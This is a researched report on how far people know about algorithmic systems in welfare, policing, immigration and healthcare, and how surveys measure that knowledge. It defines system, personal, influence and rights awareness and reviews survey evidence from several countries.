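# Public awareness of the algorithms used in public services, and how to measure it

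## What it means to be aware of an algorithm in a public service

Government agencies, police forces and hospitals use software to process large numbers of cases. It may check benefit claims for signs of fraud, search photographs for a suspect's face, point doctors to the patients most at risk, or sort visa applications into easy and hard ones. Many of the people whose cases it handles have never heard of it. Researchers use surveys, court records and interviews to find out how many people are unaware of such software and whether that matters. Campaigners and defence lawyers argue that people cannot challenge what they do not know about, and officials often hope that openness will win trust. To test either idea, researchers first have to decide what a person must know to count as aware.

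### A claimant, a score and an official

Joan, an invented claimant, has drawn a means-tested benefit for two years. One night the benefits agency runs its fraud software over all current claims, and the software scores hers 0.81 on a scale where 1 means certain fraud. The agency wants a person to look at any claim that scores above 0.75. In the morning an official finds Joan's claim in his queue, notices that she has changed address without sending a tenancy agreement, opens a review and suspends her payment. The agency sends Joan a letter asking for more information, but doesn't mention the score in it.

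The agency's software is an algorithmic system, meaning software that scores, ranks, matches or decides about people using fixed rules or patterns learned from data. An algorithm is a procedure for computing something, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, thinking of one as a computer program. With fixed rules, staff write down the condition that triggers a flag. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes a Dutch system of the mid-2000s that looked for welfare fraud by comparing a household's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. If Joan's agency had worked this way, an official could have explained in one sentence that she was flagged because she declared one resident but her water use suggested three.

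A learned model is instead built from past cases. Developers give it old claims and their outcomes, and it works out which combinations of characteristics tended to go with fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model of this kind for advances, the early payments that people can request while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record that DWP published in December 2025, the model returns the probability that a request is fraudulent.

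Learned models can still be fairly easy to understand. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, sorts visitor-visa applications with a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that software derives from past cases. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that when outside reviewers suggested trying more complex models, IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Zajko adds that people often call quite simple automation "AI". Joan could therefore be wrong about whether the software is AI and still be fully aware of it in every sense used below.

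In her case the software referred the claim to an official, who suspended the payment. This is decision support, in which an algorithmic system advises an official who formally makes the decision. In a fully automated decision, the software's output takes effect without anyone looking at it. One service can use both. DWP sends high-risk requests to an employee who approves or declines them, so it denies that the model makes automated decisions. Yet in its own record the department compares those cases with requests that are "approved automatically". Canada divides visitor visa decisions in a similar way. The system may find an applicant eligible, but an officer still screens that person for admissibility. Officers also make all the refusals, so the applicants with most reason to suspect a computer were refused by a person.

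How much that person adds is open to doubt. Officials who lack the time, context or skills to judge a case may "rubber stamp" what the software prepared. To prevent this, DWP does not show its employees the risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral, and it mixes in some randomly chosen requests. The employee therefore cannot defer to the score, but if Joan rang him to ask why he had picked her claim, he would not know.

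### Four kinds of awareness

"Was Joan aware of the algorithm?" could mean any of four things.

| Kind of awareness | What the person knows | What Joan would know |
|---|---|---|
| System awareness | That a public body uses an algorithmic system for a given task | The agency scores claims for fraud risk |
| Personal awareness | That the body applied a system to their own case | The software scored her claim |
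| Influence awareness | How the system affected the outcome of their case | The score led to the review, and the reviewing official stopped the payment |
| Rights awareness | What they may ask for or challenge when a body uses a system | She may ask for reasons, say, or appeal |

An awareness gap is the share of people whose cases a system has processed ("affected people") who lack a particular kind of awareness. Anyone reporting a gap needs to say which kind every time, because the same group of claimants can have a small gap in system awareness and a very large one in personal awareness.

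A person can have system awareness without personal awareness. Joan reads a newspaper article about the agency's fraud software and assumes it is about other people. If she also read that the agency scores every claim, she could easily infer that it scores hers. People cannot make the same inference about a system that police or caseworkers use only in some cases.

A person can know that an algorithm was used on them, which is personal awareness, and know little else about it. *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) describes people who found out about the software only because an officer mentioned in passing that "the computer" had found them. A man who hears this knows that software picked him out. He may not know that his police force routinely searches photo databases by face, which system awareness would require, or how much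 the match counted in the decision to arrest him.

Influence awareness is less independent than the others, since nobody can know how a score changed her case without knowing that there was a score. People fairly often know that an algorithm was used in their case but not how it affected the outcome. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which New York police used facial recognition to find a man who had stolen a pair of socks. When he asked for details of how they had used it, prosecutors refused on trade-secret grounds, so he had personal awareness but could not gain influence awareness. The same gap can arise at DWP, which refers some claimants for review at random. Two claimants may go through identical reviews, one because of a high score and the other because of a random draw, and the second would be wrong to blame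 her score even if the software had scored her.

To have influence awareness, on a sensible reading, Joan must know at least which step the software changed and what followed from it. Knowing which facts pushed her score up would be useful to her, but the term applies without it. The New Jersey Supreme Court drew a similar line in State v. Miles in June 2026, when it required the state to identify the facial recognition tools it had used and, separately, to hand over material on how it had used them against the defendant. The first requirement gives a defendant personal awareness, and the second provides much of what influence awareness requires.

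Finally, a person can have rights awareness without knowing about any system. Joan's neighbour, who once volunteered at an advice charity, knows that a claimant can ask for reasons and appeal, but has never heard of fraud scoring. The ways to challenge a decision differ by service. DWP has no separate process for challenging the model, so a claimant who understands ordinary appeals already knows the main route. In Canada, an applicant can contest a refusal but has no formal way to challenge the sorting category itself, as the immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari explains in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Rights awareness there includes knowing about that limit.

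### Three hard cases

A man may know that his local police use facial recognition but not that it picked him out. He has system awareness without personal awareness, which does him little good. Quran Reid spent six days in jail in 2022 over purchases made with stolen credit cards in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The detective's affidavit cited "a credible source". After days in jail, Reid learned from his lawyer that the source was facial recognition software. He recalled thinking, "Why did you pick me out of everybody?", a question that general knowledge of police methods would not have answered.

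Facial recognition also requires deciding what counts as a person's own case. The software compares a crime-scene image with every face in a database, and one widely used database holds billions of photographs from the web. One search in an Ohio assault case returned a picture of the basketball player Michael Jordan. It would be odd to say that police had applied the system to Jordan's case, because he had no case. A workable rule is to count people as affected once officials act on the result by opening a file on them, questioning them, or arresting them.

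The second person blames a computer for an official's decision. Suppose Joan tells a friend that "the computer stopped my money". She has personal awareness, and she is half right about influence, since the score started the review and the official ended the payments. Now suppose another claimant says the same thing, but his review began with a tip-off from a neighbour. He has false awareness, because he believes that a system was applied to his case when it was not. Only the agency's files could show the difference between the two cases.

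Whether someone is aware of an algorithm can depend on how a system is defined. In Haghshenas v Canada (2023), a man argued that IRCC had refused his work permit with the help of AI, through a tool called Chinook. The judge found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision, as Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes Chinook as a tool that lays out an applicant's file more conveniently, with no AI and no built-in decision algorithms. If this description is right, Chinook does not score, rank, match or decide, so Haghshenas had false awareness.

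Karas and Asadi would nonetheless class Chinook as decision support, with some reason, because the way software lays out an application can change the outcome. In another case from 2023, the same court warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if the tool gave the officer a truncated view of the application. The narrower definition still seems better to work with. If display software counted, so would every database and word processor in government, and almost everybody would have system awareness of something. The drawback is that a few applicants with a fair complaint about software will count as mistaken.

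The third person feels watched but can't name a system. People on benefits in Denmark told Amnesty International, which studied the country's automated welfare system, that being under investigation was like "sitting at the end of the gun". That feeling deserves attention in itself, but it isn't system awareness, which requires identifying at least a public body and a task. It may not even come from software. An account of the same research published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, includes disabled people worn down by constant questioning from caseworkers, and caseworkers questioned claimants long before algorithms scored them. The distinction matters for surveys, too. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), from Pennsylvania, found that far more people felt some impact from public algorithms than knew of their use.

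Canadian visa applicants are close to this third case. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 Reddit posts on Canadian immigration and closely read the roughly 5 per cent that dealt with visitor visas. One applicant described a friend whom IRCC had refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover, citing insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for the stay. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others wondered whether a US visa would speed things up, or how large a bank balance to show. They were trying to work out hidden criteria, but they rarely mentioned an algorithm. With perhaps 160 posts from a self-selected group, the study cannot show how common this is, but it does illustrate how people can sense a pattern in their treatment without knowing what produces it. Some of their guesses may well be right, but guessing correctly is not the same as knowing, and a survey that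 counts the two together will make the gap in public knowledge look smaller than it is.

### Literacy, transparency and trust

Algorithm literacy is a general understanding of how algorithms work and where people encounter them. Communication researchers measure it with scales, mostly about the internet, that test whether respondents know that search engines or social media feeds rely on algorithms and understand what these algorithms do with personal data. The scales often include a part called "awareness", which can be confusing because it covers online services, not public services such as a benefits office. A software engineer could get full marks without knowing that the agency scores her claim. Joan could get no marks and still gain personal awareness by receiving a notice (a message telling an individual that a system is or was used in their case).

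Transparency means that an institution publishes information, whereas awareness is what people end up knowing. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP fairness assessment from July 2025, the department's privacy policy tells claimants that it may use their data to detect fraud and names artificial intelligence as one method. A claimant who reads the whole policy might gain some system awareness but would learn nothing about her own request. The December record gives more detail on the model's purpose but withholds its architecture, its training data and the scale of its use. It appeared around three years after the model came into use, if the starting date given in Counsel, the barristers' magazine, is correct.

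People also may not look at the information that governments publish about algorithms. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), BritainThinks showed members of the British public examples of how government might use algorithms. They became interested, but still thought they would be unlikely to use published information in their daily lives. Canada publishes a long impact assessment of its visa system, but Das and colleagues point out that only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk call for a written explanation. In the assessment, IRCC states that the algorithm is not difficult to interpret. That may be true for an auditor who has the decision tree, but applicants were comparing bank balances on Reddit.

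Awareness can also arrive with no transparency whatever, as it did for the arrested men who heard about "the computer" from a talkative officer.

Trust is an attitude that people can hold with or without the facts. Before the letter came, Joan may have trusted the agency completely and known nothing. Francisco Arteaga knew a good deal and had mixed views. New Jersey police identified him as a robbery suspect with the help of a facial recognition search, and he spent four years in jail awaiting trial before he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, while maintaining his innocence. He told The Washington Post that he has "no problem with" police using such tools, so long as they disclose it and share how the software works. A survey with a single question about trust in police algorithms could not capture both his acceptance of the tool and his objection to the secrecy. Whether knowledge tends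 to raise or lower trust should be tested by experiment, so the definition of awareness should not assume either answer.

### Whose awareness to judge

Most surveys on this subject question the general public, which is usually the wrong group for judging the gap. Personal awareness and influence awareness apply only to people who have a case. Someone who has never claimed a benefit is correct to say that no software has scored their claim, and it would be a mistake to count them as unaware.

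System awareness makes sense for everyone, but the average can mislead. For example, an agency might score 50 of a town's 1,000 adults. If five of those 50 and 285 of the other 950 have heard of the scoring, a survey of the whole town would find that 29 per cent know about it, even though 90 per cent of those scored do not. Some affected people never enter a national sample at all. Applicants for Canadian visitor visas mostly live outside Canada, so even a careful poll of Canadian adults would miss nearly all of them.

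What the public knows about systems and rights still matters, because voters pay for these systems and can vote against them, and anyone may need a benefit next year. Lesley also argues that the public has a right to know how police use facial recognition, whether or not it has ever picked them out. Surveys of the public remain the right way to study this knowledge, but they are a poor guide to whether Joan, whose payment has been stopped, knows enough to ask the right question. Lomborg, Kaun and Scott Hansen (2023), in *Automated decision-making*, make a related case to researchers, calling for a people-centred approach that starts from people's differing capabilities and circumstances.

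The affected group should include people who were paid without a review because the software gave them a low score. They have the least reason to wonder about the software, but it affected their outcome too, and their next score may be high. Including them makes the group large. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of people whom the model profiled in a year at around one million. The first figure counts payments rather than people, and DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot say exactly how many people the group contains.

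## How many people know that public bodies use algorithms

In late 2024, 90 per cent of UK residents had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. These figures come from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute.

The sample is good. The National Centre for Social Research, a British survey organisation, keeps a panel of people it recruited at random. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024 it approached 5,650 of them, and 3,513 responded. Most answered online, but interviewers telephoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, whom surveys often miss. They weighted the answers to match the UK population.

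The researchers gave respondents a short definition of AI, told them that each of eight technologies used it to some degree, and asked whether they had heard of each one. Driverless cars were the best known, at 93 per cent. Large language models such as ChatGPT were known to 61 per cent, though that figure has probably risen since. Awareness was far lower for mental health chatbots (25 per cent), robotic care assistants (24 per cent) and software that judges how likely someone is to repay a loan (24 per cent), and lowest for the welfare technology. No more than half of respondents had heard of software that assesses cancer risk from a scan.

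The two institutes ran a similar survey in 2022/23 and found much the same awareness of the risk and eligibility tools. That survey left out Northern Ireland and questioned different people, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. ChatGPT was launched and became familiar in the same few years, but two years of frequent discussion of AI seem to have taught the public very little about its use in benefits offices.

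Having heard of a technology is also a little less than system awareness, which requires knowing that a public body uses it. Someone could know about police facial recognition from a film or a news item about China. For welfare, the researchers asked about AI for assessing eligibility and gave Universal Credit as the example, whereas DWP's published model is for detecting fraud in requests for advances. A claimant who had read about that model might fairly answer no, because detecting fraud is different from assessing eligibility, while another might answer yes on the vague assumption that benefits offices must use computers for something. The researchers also think that their sample contains too few people with weak digital skills. If such people hear less about AI, the true figure for welfare is a little below 18 per cent.

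Far more people were worried about the welfare software than had heard of it before the survey. It concerned 59 per cent of respondents. Even if that 59 per cent included everyone who had already heard of the software, at least 41 per cent of the public were worried about something they had first learned of from the questionnaire. Surveys that report only attitudes can therefore suggest an informed public debate where there has hardly been one.

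### How much people know about police facial recognition

The 90 per cent figure for facial recognition includes people who know almost nothing about it. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), published by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, measured how much people had heard or read about facial recognition in policing, rather than using a yes-or-no question. The ministry's contractor invited 9,676 people aged 16 or over in England and Wales from another randomly recruited panel, and 3,920 completed the questionnaire between 6 and 24 January 2025. Only 25 per cent had heard a lot or a fair amount, 41 per cent had heard a little, 22 per cent had heard of it but knew hardly anything, and 11 per cent had never heard of it.

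Weighting the answers reduces precision somewhat, and the ministry calculates that its 3,920 responses are about as precise as 2,706 from a simple random sample. The 95 per cent margin of error for the first figure is therefore 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,706), or about 1.6 percentage points. In the ministry's survey, 11 per cent had never heard of the technology, so 89 per cent had, which is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's result. Probably about nine in ten people have heard of police facial recognition, but about a third of the population knows hardly anything about it or has never heard of it.

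The Home Office asked about three ways police in England and Wales use facial recognition. In a retrospective search, officers compare an image, such as one from a security camera, with police photographs of people who have been in custody. With live facial recognition, a camera scans passers-by and alerts officers to anyone on a watchlist, which may include suspects or vulnerable people police want to find. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs a person in the street and checks the picture against a database.

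| Use of facial recognition | Heard a lot or a fair amount | Never heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| In general, by anyone | 50% | 2% |
| In policing | 25% | 11% |
| Retrospective search | 26% | 9% |
| Live, to find suspects | 22% | 14% |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 14% | 28% |
| Operator-initiated search | 12% | 34% |

A third of people had never heard of the operator-initiated search, even though it is the use in which a member of the public meets the officer face to face. The reason may simply be that it was the newest use.

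The Home Office also asked people who knew of police facial recognition whether they had seen or heard about police using it in their own area. Only 11 per cent had, or about one in ten of all adults. Yet every police force in England and Wales can run retrospective searches through the Police National Database, so most people know that the police have this technology but haven't heard that their own force does. The figure probably understates what people could work out, since someone who assumed that every force must use the software but had heard nothing specific would have said no. The question may also have made people think of street cameras rather than retrospective searches, which happen at a desk. Of those who had come across local use, 49 per cent had found out through social media and 29 per cent mentioned police vans.

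A minister who wants to show that the public is well informed about police facial recognition can accurately quote 90 per cent, while a critic can accurately quote 10 per cent.

### Asking without a list

The two British surveys named the technology for respondents. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, conducted in spring 2021, researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University first asked people what they knew without this help. The county contains Pittsburgh, and the city and county governments had begun to build algorithms into public services by 2016.

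The researchers first asked whether people knew of any algorithms that the city or county used to make, or help make, public-sector decisions. Eight per cent said yes, 25 per cent were unsure, and 67 per cent said no. People in the city were twice as likely to say yes as people in the suburbs. Counting the unsure as unaware raises the unaware share from 67 to 92 per cent. This seems reasonable, since someone who can't say whether they have heard of a system is not in a position to ask about it.

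Then the researchers showed respondents a list of eight local tools and asked which they had heard of before the survey. Now 66 per cent recognised at least one, and 34 per cent recognised none. More than half, 52 per cent, knew of the "smart" traffic lights, and 29 per cent knew of the predictive policing tool. Recognition was much lower for the other six tools:

- fire prediction
- child welfare screening
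- pretrial risk assessment
- rapid rehousing
- a tool that assesses whether families need help with childhood resources
- opioid overdose risk assessment, which the county was developing but had not yet put into use

The jump from 8 to 66 per cent is partly an effect of wording, but it also depends on what counts as an algorithmic system. Traffic lights that adjust to the flow of cars do not score, rank, match or decide about people, so knowing about them isn't the kind of system awareness that matters to a claimant or a defendant. Leaving them out would lower the 66 per cent, though the published figures do not show by how much. The share of residents who knew of at least one of the other, more consequential tools must lie between 29 per cent, the figure for predictive policing alone, and 66 per cent, so between 34 and 71 per cent knew of none. The researchers concluded that most of the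 high-stakes algorithms were not widely known.

These numbers are also less reliable than the British ones. The researchers emailed 7,982 local people who had joined a registry of volunteers for future research, and 1,566 (19.6 per cent) finished the questionnaire. They weighted the answers by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but warn that it would be wrong to state a margin of error for a sample of volunteers. People who sign up for university studies may follow local affairs more closely than their neighbours, in which case even 8 per cent would be too high. One hint of this is that 26 per cent of those who knew about public algorithms had learned of them in a classroom, workshop or similar setting. News was the most common source, at 48 per cent, and 24 per cent knew because an algorithm had affected them, a friend or a relative.

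The survey is still valuable because it asked about named systems in one place, which makes its answers easier to check than answers to a general question about AI in welfare. People in Pittsburgh who answered "no" were mistaken, since local governments did use such software.

### Sweden, where nearly everyone is affected

In Sweden, Denk, Hedström and colleagues (2020) reported in *Medborgarnas inställning till automatiskt beslutsfattande* (Citizens' attitudes to automated decision-making) that 20 per cent of people knew about public automation in general in 2018, and 22 per cent in 2019. The 2019 figure comes from a survey of western Sweden.

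*Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?* (Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, 2025) reports a newer, national figure for Sweden: 23.1 per cent of respondents said yes when asked whether they knew that computers make some public-sector decisions. Between September and December 2024, the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg sent postal questionnaires to 3,750 randomly chosen residents aged 16 to 90. It received 1,801 replies, a response rate of 50 per cent after excluding people who had died or moved abroad. The margin of error is about two percentage points, and the 2019 survey covered only one region, so knowledge in Sweden may not have grown in five years.

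The question uses the word "computer" and does not mention AI or algorithms. Sundberg and colleagues kept that word so that they could compare results from year to year, and they think that "AI" or "robot assistants" might have produced slightly different answers. The word "computer" does let people answer without technical vocabulary, and more than three quarters still said that they were unaware.

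In Sweden, the general public and the people affected are nearly the same group. Everyone who pays tax files a declaration each year, and the Tax Agency makes decisions using data from employers and others. The law has gradually given the agency more freedom to automate those decisions, and the agency no longer has to name a responsible official when a computer decides. Many of the respondents who said no had therefore probably had their own taxes decided by a computer a few months earlier. We can't tell how many from the survey alone, because that would require the agency's records.

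In the same survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents agreed, totally or to some extent, that it is appropriate for computers to decide on tax declarations. Since 76.9 per cent did not know that public bodies made any automated decisions, at least half of respondents were in both groups. Most opposed automated decisions on income support, a last-resort benefit that Swedish municipalities pay. Municipalities have already automated parts of that work, such as looking up applicants' income in other government registers.

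### What people know about their rights

There is less evidence on whether people know their rights, partly because the law differs between countries and partly because studies of "rights awareness" have measured quite different things.

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch data protection authority commissioned the research firm Invior to survey members of its citizens' panel in April 2025 and published the results a year later. *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, describes them in detail. Of 10,000 people invited, 1,480 completed the questionnaire, and Invior weighted the answers by age and gender only. The response rate of 15 per cent is low, and panel members may well be more interested in civic matters than most people.

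Invior showed respondents a list of rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and asked which ones they had. Eighty-nine per cent knew that they could ask what an organisation does with their data, 84 per cent that it must tell them in advance what it intends to do, and 81 per cent that they could have their data corrected or deleted. Fewer knew the right most relevant to algorithms, which lets people have a human intervene when an automated system alone makes a decision with serious consequences for them, and 37 per cent did not know of it.

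The list also contained an invented right, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent believed it was real. Many people may tick anything that sounds fair, in which case the results for the genuine rights overstate awareness. But the invented right is close to the genuine one, so someone who vaguely remembered that the GDPR restricts decisions made by computers alone could easily have chosen it. That person would still know more than someone who had never thought about the matter.

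Even a correct answer to the Dutch question may not help much in a case like Joan's, because the question concerned decisions that a machine makes alone. Someone who knows about the right to human intervention may think it covers Joan, although an official suspended her payment. The rule is written for fully automated decisions, though lawyers can argue about how much real judgement an official must add for a decision to fall outside it. The belief that organisations must announce in advance how they will use personal data could also mislead people, because they may take silence as a sign that no software was involved.

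Invior also asked its 1,480 respondents about their own experience, and 19 per cent (about 280 people) said that an organisation had made a decision against them that it could not explain. Of these, 39 per cent had not complained to anyone. When asked why, 31 per cent of those who had not complained did not know that they could, and 27 per cent did not know where or how. These answers indicate whether people knew their rights when they needed them, but they come from only about 110 people. The organisations included employers and banks as well as public bodies.

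*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) compares three countries. The market research company Kantar Sifo surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden between 18 October and 9 November 2021, with response rates of 15 to 17 per cent. The study's "awareness index" measures whether people know their rights as providers of the data that automated decision systems use, not whether they know that governments use such systems. Respondents read three statements about these rights and said whether they were not aware, somewhat aware or very aware of each, and the index is the average of the three answers.

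Respondents answered the three items consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to related questions rise and fall together, was 0.84, so the items measure one thing, which might be knowledge or confidence. Nobody tested whether people who called themselves very aware could describe even one right correctly, and the Dutch result for the invented right gives reason to question whether they could. Kaun and colleagues used the index to help predict attitudes to automation, so it does not show how many people in each country know what they may ask for. A person could also get the top score without knowing of any algorithm in a public office.

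In Britain, King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* covers public knowledge of the law. The university's Policy Institute and the civil liberties group Liberty surveyed more than 2,000 adults in June 2025 and found what they describe as significant gaps in awareness of how little regulation applies to police use of the technology. People who assume that strict rules exist may suppose that somebody else is already checking. The law is also hard to follow. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that a government consultation on a new legal framework, intended to consolidate the current "patchwork" of laws, ended in February 2026. According to *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, the government plans to include rules on facial recognition in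 a forthcoming Police Reform Bill. A new law would change the correct answers, so the 2025 survey would no longer show how well people understand their legal position.

### Who knows least

The Allegheny survey suggests that the people these systems assess most often are more likely than others to know about them, even though they tend to be poorer and may have had less schooling and less time to read the news. People who had dealt with any local government service were 2.8 times as likely to know of an algorithm as people who had not. Non-White residents were 1.87 times as likely as White residents to know that local government used algorithms. Among people who dealt with a particular service, the ratio for knowing about a tool in that service ranged from 1.2 for transport to 14.6 for public housing.

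If these ratios are roughly right, affected communities in the county were not the least aware. But that does not mean they were well informed, because a ratio does not show how many people in each group knew. Suppose that a fifth of residents are non-White. Given the 8 per cent who knew of an algorithm without being shown a list, a ratio of 1.87 would mean that about 7 per cent of White residents and 13 per cent of non-White residents knew of one, so most of the better-informed group did not. Similarly, if 2 per cent of people with no connection to public housing had heard of the rehousing tool, a ratio of 14.6 would mean that about 29 per cent of those with a connection had.

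The ratios also may not describe the people at greatest risk. Dealing with a local service ranges from transport to criminal justice, and people who deal with a housing office through their job may have answered yes, as well as its tenants. Registry members without an email address did not receive the survey, and they were more often older, African American and less educated. Weighting gives more influence to the African American residents who replied, but they may still differ from those the researchers could not reach. If people without email know less, the survey overstates awareness in the group at greatest risk. I would still put some weight on the direction of the result, since people plausibly learn how an office works by dealing with it.

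In the Home Office survey, Black respondents were significantly more likely than others to have heard a lot or a fair amount about police facial recognition, while Asian respondents were significantly more likely never to have heard of it. The Black group contained only 207 people, and the Home Office cautions that other characteristics may explain such differences. Even so, a general statement about ethnic minorities' awareness would be wrong about one of these two groups.

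Results for Asian respondents also show that concern is a poor measure of knowledge. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 52 per cent of Asian people and 57 per cent of Black people said that police facial recognition concerned them, compared with 39 per cent of the whole public. The two minority groups had similar levels of concern, although the Home Office's evidence suggests that one was better informed than the other.

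Education has a more consistent effect. In the Home Office survey, people with degrees had heard more than others about police facial recognition, and people with no qualifications were more likely never to have heard of it. The clearest evidence comes from Germany, where the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, commissioned representative surveys in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Between the first and last surveys, the share of people who said they knew little or nothing about the term "algorithm" fell from 31 to 17 per cent among those with a university-entrance certificate or a degree, but only from 75 to 68 per cent among those who had left school with a lower secondary certificate. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 44 to 51 percentage points.

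This gap is in self-rated algorithm literacy, and much of it may be a gap in vocabulary. In 2022 only 54 per cent of the less educated group had heard the word "algorithm", while 75 per cent had heard of "artificial intelligence". A man who left school at 15 may know that a computer at the jobcentre picks people out and still tell a pollster that he knows nothing about algorithms. One item in the German surveys, on the use of facial recognition in public spaces, came close to measuring system awareness, and 67 per cent of people knew of this use. In the Netherlands, 88 per cent of people who rated their digital skills highest thought that they encountered algorithms or AI every day, against 44 per cent of those who rated their skills lowest. But 40 per cent of the highest-rated group wrongly thought that they had no right to human intervention, slightly more than in the public as a whole.

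Schooling and contact with services can therefore have opposite effects on what a person knows about algorithms. If Joan left school early, the German results suggest that she is less likely than most people to know what an algorithm is. Because she has dealt with a benefits agency for two years, the Allegheny results suggest that she is more likely than most to have heard that it uses one. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to compare claimants with other people of the same education and income. The Ada Lovelace Institute's publicly available data would allow part of that comparison, because 1,319 of the respondents had low incomes. Many people on low incomes do not claim benefits, however, so even a clear result would apply less well to claimants like Joan than to people on low incomes in general.

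## Whether people know that a system was applied to them

A benefits claimant may have heard that agencies score claims and still not know that her agency scored hers. Awareness of one's own case is harder to measure than awareness that a system exists. A survey can record what people believe about their own case, but only the records of the agency or hospital can show whether they are right, and researchers have rarely had both. Journalists have come closest, by comparing police records with what arrested people and their lawyers said. Researchers have a good survey for American healthcare but no patient records to check the answers against. In welfare, Dutch officials have published a great deal about one risk model, but nobody appears to have surveyed the parents it selected about what they knew at the time.

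### Patients in the United States

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, doctors or other healthcare providers had used AI in their care. Sixteen per cent said yes, 37 per cent said no and 46 per cent were not sure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

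Patients who are not sure whether a hospital scored them lack personal awareness, as do patients who say no when it did. The unsure patients are still better placed, because they have a reason to ask. "Not sure" was probably also the most accurate answer many respondents could give, since patients would see no sign of a risk score on a nurse's screen.

Better-educated people were more likely to say that a provider had used AI. Among those with a postgraduate degree, 25 per cent said so, against 11 per cent of those with a high school diploma or less. The two groups were almost equally unsure, at 48 and 46 per cent. If nearly everyone answered, about 27 per cent of the most educated group and 43 per cent of the least educated said no. More education therefore seems to go with fewer people saying no, but not with fewer being unsure. Better-educated patients may notice more or ask more questions.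 They may also go to hospitals that use more AI, in which case some of the less educated people who said no were right. Pew's data do not show how much each explanation accounts for the difference.

Most people who said a provider had used AI on them did not think they understood the use very well. Of this group, 22 per cent thought they understood it extremely or very well, 44 per cent somewhat well, and 32 per cent not too well or not at all. So only about 3.5 per cent of all adults (22 per cent of 16 per cent) believed both that a provider had used AI on them and that they understood its use very or extremely well. Even that figure probably overstates influence awareness, because people rated their own understanding, and a patient can understand that software reads X-rays without knowing whether it changed her diagnosis.

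Most of Pew's respondents wanted to be told about AI in their health care. Seventy-two per cent called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them, 81 per cent wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, and 56 per cent wanted to know even if it only scheduled an appointment.

### Why hospital figures do not give the number of patients

The 16 per cent can be compared with the share of hospitals that use such software. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. The figures come from an American Hospital Association questionnaire, to which about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. Chang and colleagues define predictive AI as statistical or machine-learning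 models that classify people or give them a risk score, such as their chance of returning to hospital after discharge. This is close to this report's definition of an algorithmic system.

The trade publication Healthcare Dive compared the two sets of figures and reported a gap between the spread of AI and what patients know about it. Such a gap very likely exists, but subtracting 16 from 71 does not measure it, because 71 is a percentage of hospitals and 16 is a percentage of people.

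Suppose a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and runs one model, in an intensive care unit that treats 1,000 of them. The survey counts the hospital as a user of predictive AI, although the model scored only one patient in 20. A hospital that scores every patient it admits for the risk of readmission would count the same. Hospitals' answers also don't cover people who have not been admitted for years, though those people could answer Pew's question.

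Whether people say a system was applied to them also depends on what the software was used for. About nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would develop, but 67 per cent used it for scheduling and 61 per cent for billing. A patient whose bill was the only thing a model had handled could reasonably say that nobody had used AI in her healthcare.

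The share of patients who went to a hospital with predictive AI is probably above 71 per cent, because large hospitals treat more people and were more likely to use it. Ninety-six per cent of hospitals with more than 400 beds did, against 59 per cent of those with fewer than 100. Publicly owned hospitals, which matter most for a study of public services, were less likely to use it. Only 44 per cent of hospitals owned by state or local government did, compared with 80 per cent of non-profit ones, and Chang and colleagues left federal hospitals out of their analysis.

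Pew's question also covered much more than scoring. In an American Medical Association survey early in 2026, 72 per cent of responding doctors had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, and documentation and summarisation tools were among the most common uses. A patient who watched a doctor switch on an automatic note-taker could correctly answer yes to Pew. But software that writes up a conversation is not an algorithmic system, so her answer would not show personal awareness of one. Patients are more likely to notice the note-taker than the score, so the 16 per cent may include many people who know about the note-taker and nothing about the score.

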